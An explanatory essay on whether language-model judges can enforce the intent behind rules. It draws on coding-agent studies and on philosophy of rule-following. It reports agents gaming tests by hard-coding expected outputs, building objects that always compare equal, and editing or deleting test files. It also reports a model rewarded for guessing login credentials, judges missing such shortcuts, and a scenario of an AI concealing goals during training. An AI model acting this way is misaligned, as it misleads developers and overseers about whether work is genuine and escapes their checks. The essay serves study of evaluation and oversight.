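# The specification regress: why an AI judge of the spirit of a rule needs its own specification of intent

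## Rules, intentions and models that judge

The specification regress is an argument about supervising artificial intelligence with written rules. A rule never states everything its author meant, so an AI system can follow the words and defeat their purpose. One common remedy is to have a second AI system, usually a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, judge whether the first respected the spirit of the rule. According to the regress argument, the second system has the same problem, because its written instructions and its training also capture the author's meaning imperfectly. A third system that checked the second would have the same problem, as would any system added after it. Philosophers call such a chain, in which every link needs support from another, a regress.

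Developers now rely on language models as judges to train new AI systems, test them before release and monitor them in use, so it matters how widely the argument applies.

### Intent, specification and the gap between them

The *intent* behind a rule is what its author wants the rule to achieve, including in cases the author never considered. A *specification* is any explicit statement of what someone wants: a rule in plain English, a suite of software tests, a scoring formula, a checklist for graders. Both give verdicts on cases. Write I(x) for the verdict of the intent on a case x, acceptable or unacceptable, and S(x) for the verdict of the specification. The *specification gap* is the set of cases on which the two differ:

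G = {x : S(x) ≠ I(x)}

A case can fall into this set because the rule forbids either too much or too little. A café sign reading "no dogs" forbids guide dogs, which the owner probably did not mean to turn away, and allows goats, which the owner would not want inside.

Part of the problem is the wording of rules. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) distinguish ambiguity, where a term has several separate meanings, from vagueness, where a single meaning has unclear boundaries. The word "harmful" is both ambiguous and vague. It may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even a reader who settles on emotional harm will find some cases hard to classify.

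Exact language does not remove the gap, though. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes an early case from GenProg, a program that repaired other programs by a process modelled on evolution. Its task was to sort a list, but the checker verified only that the output was in order, and GenProg returned an empty list. The condition "the output is in order" is not vague, and an empty list satisfies it, but whoever wrote the check had not thought of that case.

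Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) defines it as raising a proxy reward without improving the true objective, and identifies the test suite as the proxy in automated programming.

### A coding agent and its tests

The rest of the discussion uses an example from programming. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, writing code and running commands. A software test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a known input and compares the result with an expected output. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent "all tests must pass; do not edit the tests". The developer wants a program that works, and regards the tests as evidence that it does.

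An agent has to write a function that computes shipping costs, and the tests cover three parcels. The agent writes code that recognises those three parcels and returns their expected prices. It has followed the letter of the instruction, since every test passes and the test files are untouched, but it has violated the spirit because the function is useless for any other parcel.

Another agent writes a correct function, but one test still fails because its expected price contradicts the developer's price list. The agent corrects the price in the test and reports the change. This breaks the letter of the instruction, but the developer is glad of the change after reading the report.

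Real agents do both. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took tasks from two standard sets of programming problems and altered the tests to contradict the task descriptions, so that an agent could pass only by taking a shortcut. Their loosest instruction, almost the same as the one above, was to follow the specification, pass all tests and not modify the tests. Some agents wrote code that detected the test and returned the answer needed to pass. Others built objects that counted as equal to anything, or counted a test's calls to a function so that it could return a different answer the second time. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls the two main routes "visible-test overfitting", where the agent fits its code to the known tests, and "test-oracle tampering", where it changes the tests themselves.

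The same experiments include a well-meant edit. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, encountered a test that required two references to the same Python class to be different objects, which is impossible. The model reversed the test's condition and left a comment explaining why. Zhong and colleagues counted this as cheating because their instructions told the agent to stop and report any flawed test. Gabor and colleagues call such corrections arguably desirable, even though they violate an explicit order. The two groups agree about what the agent did but differ over what a developer in that position would want. A developer who had asked for a report would have reason to object to a repair made without one, whereas the developer in the shipping example would have approved.

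A more detailed instruction can greatly reduce cheating. Zhong and colleagues replaced the loosest wording with one that told agents to examine the tests critically, stop if they found a flawed one, and not shape the code around it. On one group of tasks, the cheating rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1%. With the same wording, the rate for o3, an older OpenAI model, was still 33%.

### A formal check and a semantic evaluator

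The developer could enforce the instruction with a *formal check*, a fixed test that a computer can run without interpreting anything. The obvious check here is to compare the test files before and after the agent's work. This takes little compute and is perfectly repeatable, but it gives the wrong result for both agents in the example.

| What the agent did | Have the test files changed? | Is this what the developer wanted? |
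|---|---|---|
| Wrote a general solution | No | Yes |
| Hard-coded the expected outputs | No | No |
| Corrected a plainly wrong test | Yes | Yes |
| Deleted a failing test | Yes | No |

Gabor and colleagues ran this check on three commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, using 154 hard problems from programming contests. Nine of the problems had tests that were faulty or accepted only one of several right answers. On those nine, the agents hard-coded answers in 9 of 27 runs and never touched a test file. On the other 145, Codex and Claude Code hard-coded answers in four runs, again without changing a test file. The check did catch Gemini, which deleted the test script in 3.4% of its runs on these 145 problems and altered it in 0.7%, but all of those runs had produced a correct program. The deletions look like a habit of tidying up. Gabor and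 colleagues still classed them as misbehaviour because few developers would want their test script removed. That is again a judgement about intent, which they could not have made by comparing files alone.

Better formal checks exist. The same experiment included hidden tests so that hard-coded answers would fail. These caught much of the hard-coding, but in three runs Claude Code passed the visible and hidden tests with a rule of thumb that did not solve the general problem. A few genuine attempts failed a hidden test because they were slow or missed an unusual input. Zhong and colleagues tried making the test files read-only, which prevents edits but not hard-coding. Read-only files would also have stopped the agent that corrected the wrong price.

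A *semantic evaluator* addresses the question in the right-hand column of the table. It decides by the meaning of the rule and the behaviour rather than by a fixed formal test. An experienced colleague reviewing the code is a semantic evaluator, and so is a language model in the same role, which is called a *judge*. The research literature calls the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", which *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes as using language models to evaluate outputs against explicit criteria. The paper attributes the practice's spread to the cost of human evaluation and the weakness of older automatic measures, which compare surface wording and often disagree with human readers on complex tasks.

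On the contest problems with sound tests, judges did well. GPT-5 caught every known case of hacking and wrongly flagged one honest solution, though the data contained only twelve examples of hacking. Zhong and colleagues found that judges did worse on larger programs: two Claude models from 2025 caught 86% to 89% of the shortcuts in short contest problems, but only 42% to 65% in realistic projects with many files. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures are weaker evidence of what judges can do today than of the effect of difficulty.

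### The parts of a judge

A judge starts as a base model, a neural network trained to predict text using a very large collection of writing. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and answer questions. Whatever understanding the judge has of words such as "legitimate" or "cheating" comes from these two stages. The developer who sets up the judge usually uses an existing model and took no part in either stage.

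The developer does write the prompt, the text that the model receives with each case. It assigns the task and normally includes a *rubric*, the written criteria that the judge has to apply. Gabor and colleagues prompt the model to act as an expert code reviewer. Their rubric lists five patterns of true reward hacking, including reading the expected answers from the test files, hard-coding outputs for known inputs, and attempting to modify the tests. It lists two more patterns as possibly legitimate shortcuts. One is detecting specific test patterns and returning precomputed answers, which the rubric describes as perhaps a valid optimisation. This is close to the hard-coding listed as reward hacking a few lines earlier, and the judge has to draw the line between them itself.

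This judge received only the problem statement and the agent's finished program. GPT-5's two misses on the problems with faulty tests both involved a problem with an incorrect test case. Because the judge had no access to the tests, a program altered to pass the incorrect test case may have looked like an honest mistake. The judge in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) has a very similar task, but it runs on GLM-5, receives one edit at a time, and has a prompt stating that some of the test files contradict themselves.

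Finally, the judge returns a verdict. In the first of these two designs, the verdict consists of a yes or no on reward hacking, a separate yes or no on shortcuts, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short explanation with evidence from the code. Other judges give a grade or choose the better of two answers, and some developers have several judges vote on the same case.

Both rubrics list modification of the tests as hacking, and neither makes an exception for a test that is plainly wrong. A judge that received the corrected shipping price and applied either rubric literally would classify the change as hacking, as the file comparison does. A judge that read the rubric less literally might not, but it would then be relying on its training for a view of what the developer wanted. A judge's score therefore depends on both the rubric and the model's reading of it.

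### Where developers use judges

Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, was an early use of a model to apply written principles. Models now act as judges at three points in the life of an AI system.

A judge can supply the reward during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical score, the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. *Optimisation pressure* is the repeated selection or training of a system for high scores from an evaluator. It favours any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that scores well only because the evaluator made a mistake.

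In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used this arrangement to train a small open model to answer questions in medicine and science. Each question had its own rubric. A judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. They point out that this kind of training teaches a model to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, which may not serve the aim behind the rubric.

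Commercial models are under this pressure too, whatever produces the score. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that some training environments, in which the model operated a computer, had inadvertently rewarded it for guessing login credentials. Related behaviour then appeared in environments outside that training. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from later training runs.

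Before release, developers use judges to grade a finished model's conduct. Anthropic's main instrument for this is an automated behavioural audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of an earlier round, describes about 2,300 sessions in which one model plays out scenarios with the model under test and a separate judge model scores the behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions. In the September 2026 audit, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than the earlier Claude Opus 5 but ignored explicit constraints less often than previous models. A judge can score only the behaviour that the scenarios bring out, and Anthropic acknowledged that the audit had thin coverage of very long tasks and of situations with several agents.

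The third use of a judge is to check an agent's actions while it works. Claude Code's auto mode, launched on 24 March (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*), replaces most requests for the user's permission with a judge that reviews actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a rubric with more than twenty rules on what to block, a list of exceptions, and a set of "user intent rules" for deciding what the user has authorised. The judge sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic withholds the agent's own commentary so that the agent cannot persuade the judge to approve an action.

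In Anthropic's tests, this judge blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history.

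Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced its extension to most Claude apps. The case for it rests on a comparison with people. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their routine permission requests. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. This is strong evidence that the judge catches clearly dangerous commands better than a person reviewing routine requests, but weaker evidence that it catches subtle departures from what a user wanted. Auto mode, as Anthropic described it at launch, also would not have examined either agent in the shipping example, because edits to files inside the project skip the judge.

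Two questions remain for any of these uses. The first is whether a judge closes the specification gap, so that its verdict matches the intent in every case, or narrows the gap, or only moves it into the rubric and the model's training. The second is whether, if one judge falls short, more judges voting on the same case or checking one another's verdicts would bring the outcome closer to what the author of the rule wanted.

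## The regress argument, premise by premise

According to the regress argument, nobody can guarantee that a judge's verdicts match the intent in every case, however many evaluators they add. The argument has five steps:

1. A judge's verdict depends on its rubric, its training and the material it receives about the case.
2. Each of these captures the intent imperfectly.
3. So in some cases the verdict departs from the intent.
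4. An evaluator added to catch those cases works in the same way, from a rubric, training and material of its own.
5. So no finite stack of evaluators guarantees agreement with the intent.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are premises. Steps 3 and 5 are meant to follow from them.

### Support for the premises

Few people would dispute premise 1. *RubricCraft* (2026), a study of faults in grading criteria, distinguishes the same three sources of grading error: the judge itself, the specification it works from, and what it can see. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge that had to find unsupported claims without access to the source caught them all only because it labeled every claim unsupported. A case from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) shows that training matters too. The rubric required output in Chinese, but the model DeepSeek V4 Pro approved an English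 answer because it matched the language of the user's request. The rubric contained no such exception, so the model had probably acquired the preference in training.

Premise 2 concerns how much of the intent a specification conveys. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss OpenAI's detailed rubric for detecting political bias in ChatGPT's answers. The rubric relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which people from different political traditions understand differently. OpenAI could define those terms, but the definitions would contain other terms that people also understand differently.

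Using worked examples instead of definitions also leaves the intent open. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) reports an experiment in which a panel of language models decided which rules an automated verifier could check. The rules included some from the EU AI Act and some from FINRA, which regulates brokers in the United States. A fuller rubric, with a decision procedure and eight worked examples, reduced the share of contested rules by 31 percentage points for the AI Act and 20 for FINRA. When the researchers replaced the examples with eight others that were equally correct, the panel settled a partly different set of rules. It was right about 76% of the rules it settled with the new examples, compared with 58% with the original ones. The rubric's author could have chosen either set of examples without making a mistake, and nothing in the rubric would have shown which was better.

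The step from premise 2 to step 3 is not strictly valid, because flaws in the rubric and the training can cancel out. A judge whose rubric bans every change to a test might still approve the corrected shipping price if its training leads it to read the ban loosely. Step 3 follows only if the flaws fail to cancel out in at least one case. That is a safe assumption when new kinds of case keep arriving, but not for every rule. For example, someone writing a rule about noughts and crosses could list every possible position and leave no gaps.

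### Two levels of the shipping example

The shipping-cost program illustrates the argument. One agent hard-coded the three expected prices, and another corrected a test whose price contradicted the developer's price list. Suppose a third agent also finds a test that disagrees with the list and changes it to match, but the developer had chosen that price deliberately because one customer has a contract at an old rate. The contract is in the developer's email, where no evaluator can see it.

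The file comparison is still wrong about the first two agents. It correctly rejects the third agent's change, although the check has nothing to do with contracts.

The developer adds a judge whose rubric lists both hard-coding and any change to a test as violations. The judge catches the hard-coded prices but still rejects the useful correction. To fix this, the developer adds a *meta-judge*, an evaluator that grades another evaluator's verdicts. The developer tells it to overturn a verdict if the judge applied the ban on changing tests too literally, for example where a test contradicted the developer's own documents. The meta-judge approves the useful correction, but for the same reason it also approves the third agent's change, and a customer gets the wrong bill.

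| What the agent did | What the developer wants | File comparison | Judge | Judge and meta-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded the expected prices | Reject | Accept (wrong) | Reject | Reject |
| Corrected a plainly wrong price | Accept | Reject (wrong) | Reject (wrong) | Accept |
| "Corrected" a deliberate price | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept (wrong) |

The file comparison made two errors and the judge made one. The meta-judge corrected the judge's error but made a new one. A meta-judge that could read the contract would get all three cases right, but if the regress argument is correct, it would fail on some other case, perhaps one where the contract had expired.

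### Closing, narrowing and moving the gap

Let G₀ be the specification gap before the developer adds an evaluator and G₁ the gap afterwards. The evaluator *closes* the gap if G₁ is empty. It *narrows* the gap if G₁ is smaller than G₀ on some suitable measure, such as the share of everyday cases that fall into the gap. It *moves* the gap if G₁ contains cases that were not in G₀, which can happen even when the gap narrows.

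The *relocation claim* is that a semantic evaluator moves the specification gap into its own rubric and training without closing it. The *narrowing claim* is that the new gap is smaller than the original. Both claims can be true, so evidence that judges work well does not refute the relocation claim, and a proof that judges are fallible does not refute the narrowing claim.

The premises of the regress argument support the relocation claim but do not settle the narrowing claim, because a judge that errs in half of all cases and a judge that errs in one case in a million both capture the intent imperfectly. Similarly, Step 5 rules out a guarantee but does not show that the gap stays the same size from one level to the next. If every level halved the gap, ten levels would leave less than a thousandth of it, though it would never close completely. The gap might also stay the same or grow, depending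 on whether the evaluators make the same mistakes.

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests whether a language model can turn a programming problem, stated in ordinary English, into a formal specification for Verus, a tool that checks programs by mathematical proof. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications that compiled without errors for 527 problems. This formal check shows only that a specification is well formed. When the researchers checked the specifications against concrete test cases, 336 passed and 191 failed. They then asked the same model to judge whether each specification was correct. It caught 142 of the 191 faulty ones and approved the other 49. It also rejected 26 of the 336 good ones.

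Someone who relied on the compiler alone would therefore have accepted 191 faulty specifications. The judge gave 75 wrong verdicts, a reduction of about 60%, but it also introduced a new kind of error by rejecting 26 good specifications that the compiler had accepted. The judge was the same model that had written the specifications, so the improvement did not require a better or different model. The test cases are only a stand-in for what the problem's author wanted, and a specification that passed them all could still be wrong about an untested input.

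How much a gap matters also depends on which cases arise. A gap that covers one case in a thousand in ordinary use could cover a much larger share of an agent's work under optimisation pressure. The narrowing claim can therefore be true when a judge reviews finished work but false when the same judge is used as a source of reward.

### Vicious and harmless regresses

An endless series can be harmless. Every natural number has a successor, for example, and few people object to that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* illustrates a more troubling kind with a bag of sugar. Anne borrows the bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end, so nobody in the chain supplied the sugar in the first place.

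A regress is *vicious* in this way if nothing is settled until every level is settled. The encyclopedia uses Bob Hale's word "transmissive" for explanations in which each member of the series gets the feature from the next. In a non-transmissive explanation, each member has the feature for a separate reason. Peter Klein, for example, holds that a justified belief requires an endless supply of further reasons, but he denies that this is vicious. He argues that one proposition can be a reason for another simply by making it more probable, whether or not anyone has traced the reasons behind the first.

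A judge's accuracy does not come from a judge above it. GPT-5.3-Codex caught 142 faulty specifications without a meta-judge, and a meta-judge's approval would not have made those verdicts more correct. A developer who wants to release fewer bad programs can treat the regress as harmless if one or two levels of judging work well enough on their own.

Trust in a judge, however, can have the same structure as the borrowed sugar. If a developer trusts a judge only because a meta-judge approved its verdicts, that trust is no better justified than the developer's trust in the meta-judge.

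*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) presents a strong version of this objection. It argues that generation and evaluation by language models are of the same "epistemic type", so using one to justify the other is circular, and neither a better model nor a better-calibrated evaluator would remove the circle. The objection has force against a system in which models are checked only by other models, but it does not show that their verdicts carry no information. In the Verus experiment, 64% of all the specifications were good, compared with 86% of those the judge approved. The researchers could establish this because their test cases did not depend on the model's opinion. An outside source of verdicts, such as a test or the rule's author, breaks the circle, at least for the cases it covers.

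### Stating the intent and verifying it

A developer who sets up a judge has to *state* the intent to it and then *verify* that the judge has understood it. Success at one does not ensure success at the other. For example, "The program must work for any parcel" may be enough for a capable judge to reject hard-coded prices, but the developer still would not know how the judge would handle a special contract.

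The developer could also verify a judge without a good statement of the rule, by giving verdicts on a few hundred past cases and comparing them with the judge's. This would measure how often the judge agrees with the developer on similar cases. It would show little about how the judge handles rare cases, or unusual ones that an agent might learn to produce.

The regress argument is stronger as an argument about verification than about communication. Good evidence that language models grasp the purpose of rules would show that a developer can convey an intent without spelling it out, but it would not let the developer tell whether the judge has understood that intent in a new case. The kind of guarantee that step 5 rules out would require both conveying the intent and being able to check that the judge has understood it.

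### Kant and Hart on rules for applying rules

Versions of the argument are much older than language models. Immanuel Kant gave one in *The Analytic of Principles*, part of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Kant describes judgement as the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule. If logic tried to provide general instructions for doing this, the instructions would be another rule, and people would need judgement to apply it. Kant concludes that people can practise judgement but cannot learn it from instruction. A physician or a judge may know the rules of the profession well enough to teach them and still misapply them. Examples sharpen judgement, according to Kant, but they seldom fit a rule exactly, and they can encourage people to use rules as mere formulas.

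This means that no rubric can give an AI judge the ability to apply a rubric. A language model has to get that ability from its training. Kant's regress therefore shows that a hypothetical judge consisting only of written rules would fail, but it does not settle how well a trained judge might do.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar argument about courts in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly applies to cars, but may or may not apply to bicycles or roller skates. Courts have canons of interpretation, general principles for reading legal texts, to help with such cases. Hart writes that canons "cannot eliminate, though they can diminish, these uncertainties", because they are themselves general rules whose terms need interpretation. Hart accepts counterparts of both the relocation claim and the narrowing claim.

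*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this legal tradition to AI through twelve interpretive strategies adapted from its canons and a procedure for refining rules. The procedure made judgements more consistent. Evaluators can still consistently apply a reading that the rulemaker would reject, and the paper acknowledges that the procedure does not guarantee agreement with the rulemaker's intent.

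Hart also explains why some rules leave much larger gaps than others. A rule against killing works well because very few circumstances would change anyone's mind about a killing, and lawmakers can list the main exceptions, such as self-defence. A duty to take "reasonable care" covers such varied situations that nobody could specify in advance what it requires. Fixing the meaning of terms rigidly does not solve the problem, because the rule then applies to cases its drafters would have wanted to exclude. A strict ban on editing tests, for example, also forbids the agent from correcting a plainly wrong price.

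Hart adds that lawmakers could provide for every case in advance if the world had a limited number of features and people knew them all. But they cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are partly unsettled. Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have thought about a child's electric toy car. When one appears, officials have to weigh quiet against the child's enjoyment, and the aim of the rule becomes definite on this point only after they do.

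This complicates the regress argument, which assumes that the author's intent determines a correct verdict, which the judge could miss. Often it does, even in unforeseen cases: the developer in the shipping example may never have imagined hard-coded prices but would certainly reject them. But where the author's aims conflict and the author has not chosen between them, I(x) has no settled value. A judge that decides such a case is choosing on the author's behalf, and a meta-judge that overrules it replaces that choice with another.

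The English case *Garner v Burr* (1951) shows how hard it can be to tell an error from a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* (2002) describes how Lawrence Burr fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and towed it along a road behind a tractor. The law forbade using a vehicle on the road without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted Burr, apparently because they did not consider a chicken coop a vehicle. The appeal court reversed the decision because the law was meant to protect road surfaces, which iron wheels could damage. Both courts knew what "vehicle" meant, but they seem to have differed over how far to pursue the law's purpose when a criminal penalty was at stake. The appeal court's reading prevailed because the court had authority over the magistrates, and the court needed no further canon to show that its reading was right.

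### Wittgenstein's reply

Section 201 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains the best-known version of the regress. It begins with the paradox that no rule could determine what to do, because any action can fit the rule under some interpretation. In an earlier section, Wittgenstein argues that a further interpretation would not help, since it would need support just as much.

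*Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) applies this thought to AI. Any rule or goal that people give a machine has an unspecifiable number of interpretations, and an advanced machine may find a valid one that people do not approve of. An agent that satisfies "all tests must pass" by hard-coding three prices has found such an interpretation.

Wittgenstein goes on to call the paradox a misunderstanding, because it assumes that a person must interpret a rule before following it. He says "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and people display it when they obey or break the rule in actual cases. A traveller usually follows a signpost without consulting a second rule about how to read it, having learned to go by signposts where there is an established custom of using them. On this account, the regress never starts in ordinary cases.

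Scholars disagree about what takes the place of interpretation. Some readers of Kant think the regress shows that understanding must rest on an immediate act, a kind of direct grasp that no rule governs, and some read Wittgenstein the same way. Makkai (2021), in *The Art of Judgment*, argues that this misses both philosophers' point, which is that people must exercise judgement. Makkai sees an immediate act beneath the rules as another way to avoid judging, and thinks people may want to avoid judging because their judgements reveal something about them.

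Lane argues in *Resolution in §201 of the Philosophical Investigations* that section 201 undermines itself, and so doubts that it supports any definite theory of rule-following. If Lane is right, nobody can cite the section as an established account of how the regress ends. The observation about signposts does not depend on that dispute. People follow many rules successfully without an endless series of interpretations, and any account of rules has to allow for this.

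Makkai's reading implies that adding a meta-judge to a stack of AI evaluators does not remove the need for judgement, because the meta-judge also has to decide whether its own instructions fit the case. The same reading gives no reason to regard the first judge's verdict as worthless until another evaluator approves it.

Wittgenstein's reply does not show that a language model has learned the right custom. In the *Investigations*, he asks who is right if two people react differently to the same order and training. Among people, shared practice usually settles the question. A model trained on human writing may have learned much of that practice, or only something that matches it in familiar cases.

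### The premises in dispute

The dispute is therefore over premises 2 and 4. Premise 2 is hard to deny as stated, but "imperfectly" leaves open the degree of imperfection, which is what matters. If training gives a judge a good grasp of what people mean by their rules, the judge may be able to recover most of the intent lost in the rubric. But a better rubric will not be enough if training adds distortions of its own.

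Premise 4 is open to a different challenge. An added evaluator may also have a rubric and training, but its blind spots may differ from the first judge's. It may see a contract that the first judge did not see, or have learned from different data. Wittgenstein describes someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that its contents are true. A meta-judge that repeated every mistake of the judge below it would be no more useful than the second copy. The Verus experiment shows that even a model reviewing its own work need not repeat all its mistakes.

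## Does a trained judge already understand the intent?

Premise 2 of the regress argument treats a judge's training, like the rubric, as an imperfect record of the intent, but the two are very different. A rubric is about a page that a developer wrote for one task, while a language model has learned from a vast amount of writing in which people make rules, bend them and argue about what they were for. If the model learned what rules are for from this writing, it could fill the gaps in a short rubric much as an experienced colleague would. It would have learned the kind of custom that, according to Wittgenstein, lets people follow a signpost without a second rule for reading it.

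This objection succeeds only if models have such an understanding and judges use it when they have a rubric to apply. The evidence is fairly strong that models have it, but mixed on whether judges use it.

### Rules with a text and a purpose

Legal researchers have a simple way to separate the letter of a rule from its spirit. They describe a rule and its purpose, then write four short stories in which someone breaks the text, defeats the purpose, does both or does neither. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, report five experiments that used such stories to test 13 language models. One rule bans dogs from a restaurant so that noisy pets do not disturb the customers:

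| Who enters the restaurant | Breaks the text? | Defeats the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer with an unruly dog | Yes | Yes |
| A blind customer with a trained guide dog | Yes | No |
| A customer with a naughty pet monkey | No | Yes |
| Colleagues meeting for dinner | No | No |

The other rules banned vehicles in a park, shoes in an apartment and the shooting of wild animals. People and models rated how strongly they agreed that the person in the story had broken the rule, on a scale from 1 to 7.

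These stories had been online for some time, so a model might have memorised how people responded to them. The researchers wrote a matching set of new stories and gave it to four models whose training data ended before the new stories appeared: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2. They ran each model 240 times and compared its ratings with those of 115 people. Each person rated either the old stories or the new ones, as did the model in each run.

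Text and purpose both affected all four models' ratings, in the old stories and the new. Breaking the text raised people's ratings by 3.08 points in the old stories and 2.78 in the new. It raised the models' ratings by 3.08 to 4.2 points in the old stories and 2.62 to 3.54 in the new. Defeating the purpose raised the models' ratings by 1.7 to 2.56 points in the old stories and 2.43 to 3.19 in the new. The researchers had designed the two sets to match, and were surprised that both people and models gave the text less weight in the new one. They take this as a sign that the models respond to subtle features of a case that also affect people. The result is suggestive, but the shift among people was so small that it explained less than a thousandth of the variation in their ratings.

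A second experiment used newer and cheaper models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers varied the wording of the instructions and sometimes reversed the scale, so that 1 meant strong agreement. They then averaged the models' ratings for each kind of case and compared these averages with people's. The median correlation was 0.91 and the lowest was 0.775, where 1 would mean the two sets of averages rose and fell exactly together.

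Correlations this high are weaker evidence than they look. Let T be the amount by which breaking the text raises people's ratings, and P the amount by which defeating the purpose does. If nothing else affects the ratings, a judge that ignored purpose completely would still have a correlation with people of

T / √(T² + P²)

Nunes and colleagues give both values for an older group of people, who had to wait 15 seconds before saying whether someone broke the rule. Breaking the rule's text raised the share who said yes by 0.657, and defeating its purpose raised it by 0.242. The formula gives 0.94, so a judge with no grasp of purpose could match those people's averages almost perfectly. The effect of purpose itself is better evidence. It was statistically significant in every model, under every wording and with both versions of the scale.

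People who have to answer within four seconds give more weight to a rule's purpose than people who have to wait. The researchers added reminders about these time limits to the models' prompts, although a reminder does not change how long a model computes before a one-token answer. The reminders had no effect on GPT-4o or Llama 3.2, but they changed the answers of Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and all four of the newer small models. Two of the small models shifted in the same direction as people, and two did not. The researchers count it as a sign of competence when the reminders have no effect. A developer setting up a judge might worry more about the other models, because a sentence irrelevant to the case changed their verdicts.

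The last experiment varied how much five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, reasoned before answering. Most applied the rules the same way at low, medium and high effort, although Sonnet 5 gave the rules' text somewhat less weight as effort increased. This suggests that how the models interpret a rule does not depend on working through the case step by step.

The experiments are a limited test of premise 2 because the stories stated what each rule was for. They showed that the models could apply a stated purpose, but not that they could work out an unstated one. In the shipping example, a model could easily guess that the tests are there to show that the program works, but not that one customer has a contract at an old rate. The experiments also compare models with the average person, who may read a rule differently from its author.

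Even so, the results count against any version of premise 2 in which a judge has only the words of a rule to go on. When current models are given the sign "no dogs" and the reason for it, their judgments about the guide dog and the monkey differ from what the sign's words alone would imply.

### Knowing what people value

A broader version of the objection concerns human values in general. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had argued for years that people would struggle to tell a powerful AI what they wanted. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares wrote that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor". In a talk, he illustrated the danger with the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which floods the room because it was told only to fill a cauldron.

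Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 had made this part of the problem look much easier. Barnett distinguished between an instruction that fails because it doesn't capture what the speaker wants and one that fails because the recipient doesn't want to carry it out. Solving the first problem would require an explicit function that separates good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person does. Anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer, so Barnett expected that later models could serve as that function. The post does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

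Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting human values into an AI's preferences, which determine what it tries to bring about. The complexity of those values matters because it increases how much has to go into the preferences. Yudkowsky compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which might be part of the machine if anyone could build one but don't solve the main problem.

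Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, explained why knowledge should be easier to instil than preferences. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, and the flawed reasoning behind them tends to cause errors in other subjects too. But a system that cares less about human welfare need not be any worse at astrophysics or economics. Another participant objected that developers can also correct preferences, by rewarding good conduct during training. Bensinger replied that an AI with some unrelated goal might behave equally well in training because it expected this to serve that goal, and then the rewards would not remove the goal.

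The two sides therefore disagree about what would count as evidence. Barnett relies on behaviour, and offered to bet that AI systems would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people. Yudkowsky and Bensinger think good answers show little about a system's preferences, because they would expect a sufficiently capable system to give good answers whatever its preferences. One participant asked what observation could show that a model only predicts human preferences and does not share them, and nobody proposed a test that both sides would accept.

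Later contributions have not settled the matter. Barnett restated the argument a year later, regretting some careless wording but maintaining that language models usually do what their users mean and rarely cause disasters by taking instructions too literally. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) argues that future AI will be of a different type that pursues its goals ruthlessly unless researchers make a conceptual breakthrough. If so, the good conduct of today's language models is little evidence of how it will behave. Some of the original disagreement may also have been over the meaning of "values". One commenter thought that Barnett meant the values people express when asked, while MIRI meant those they would arrive at after ideal reflection.

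Barnett's claim is more relevant to a judge. A judge only has to give the right verdict on whether the shipping program does what the developer wanted; it does not have to want the program to work. But a modest version of Yudkowsky's distinction still applies, because a judge can have the right information about a case and still base its verdict on something else. An ordinary rubric can cause this even if the judge has no hidden goal.

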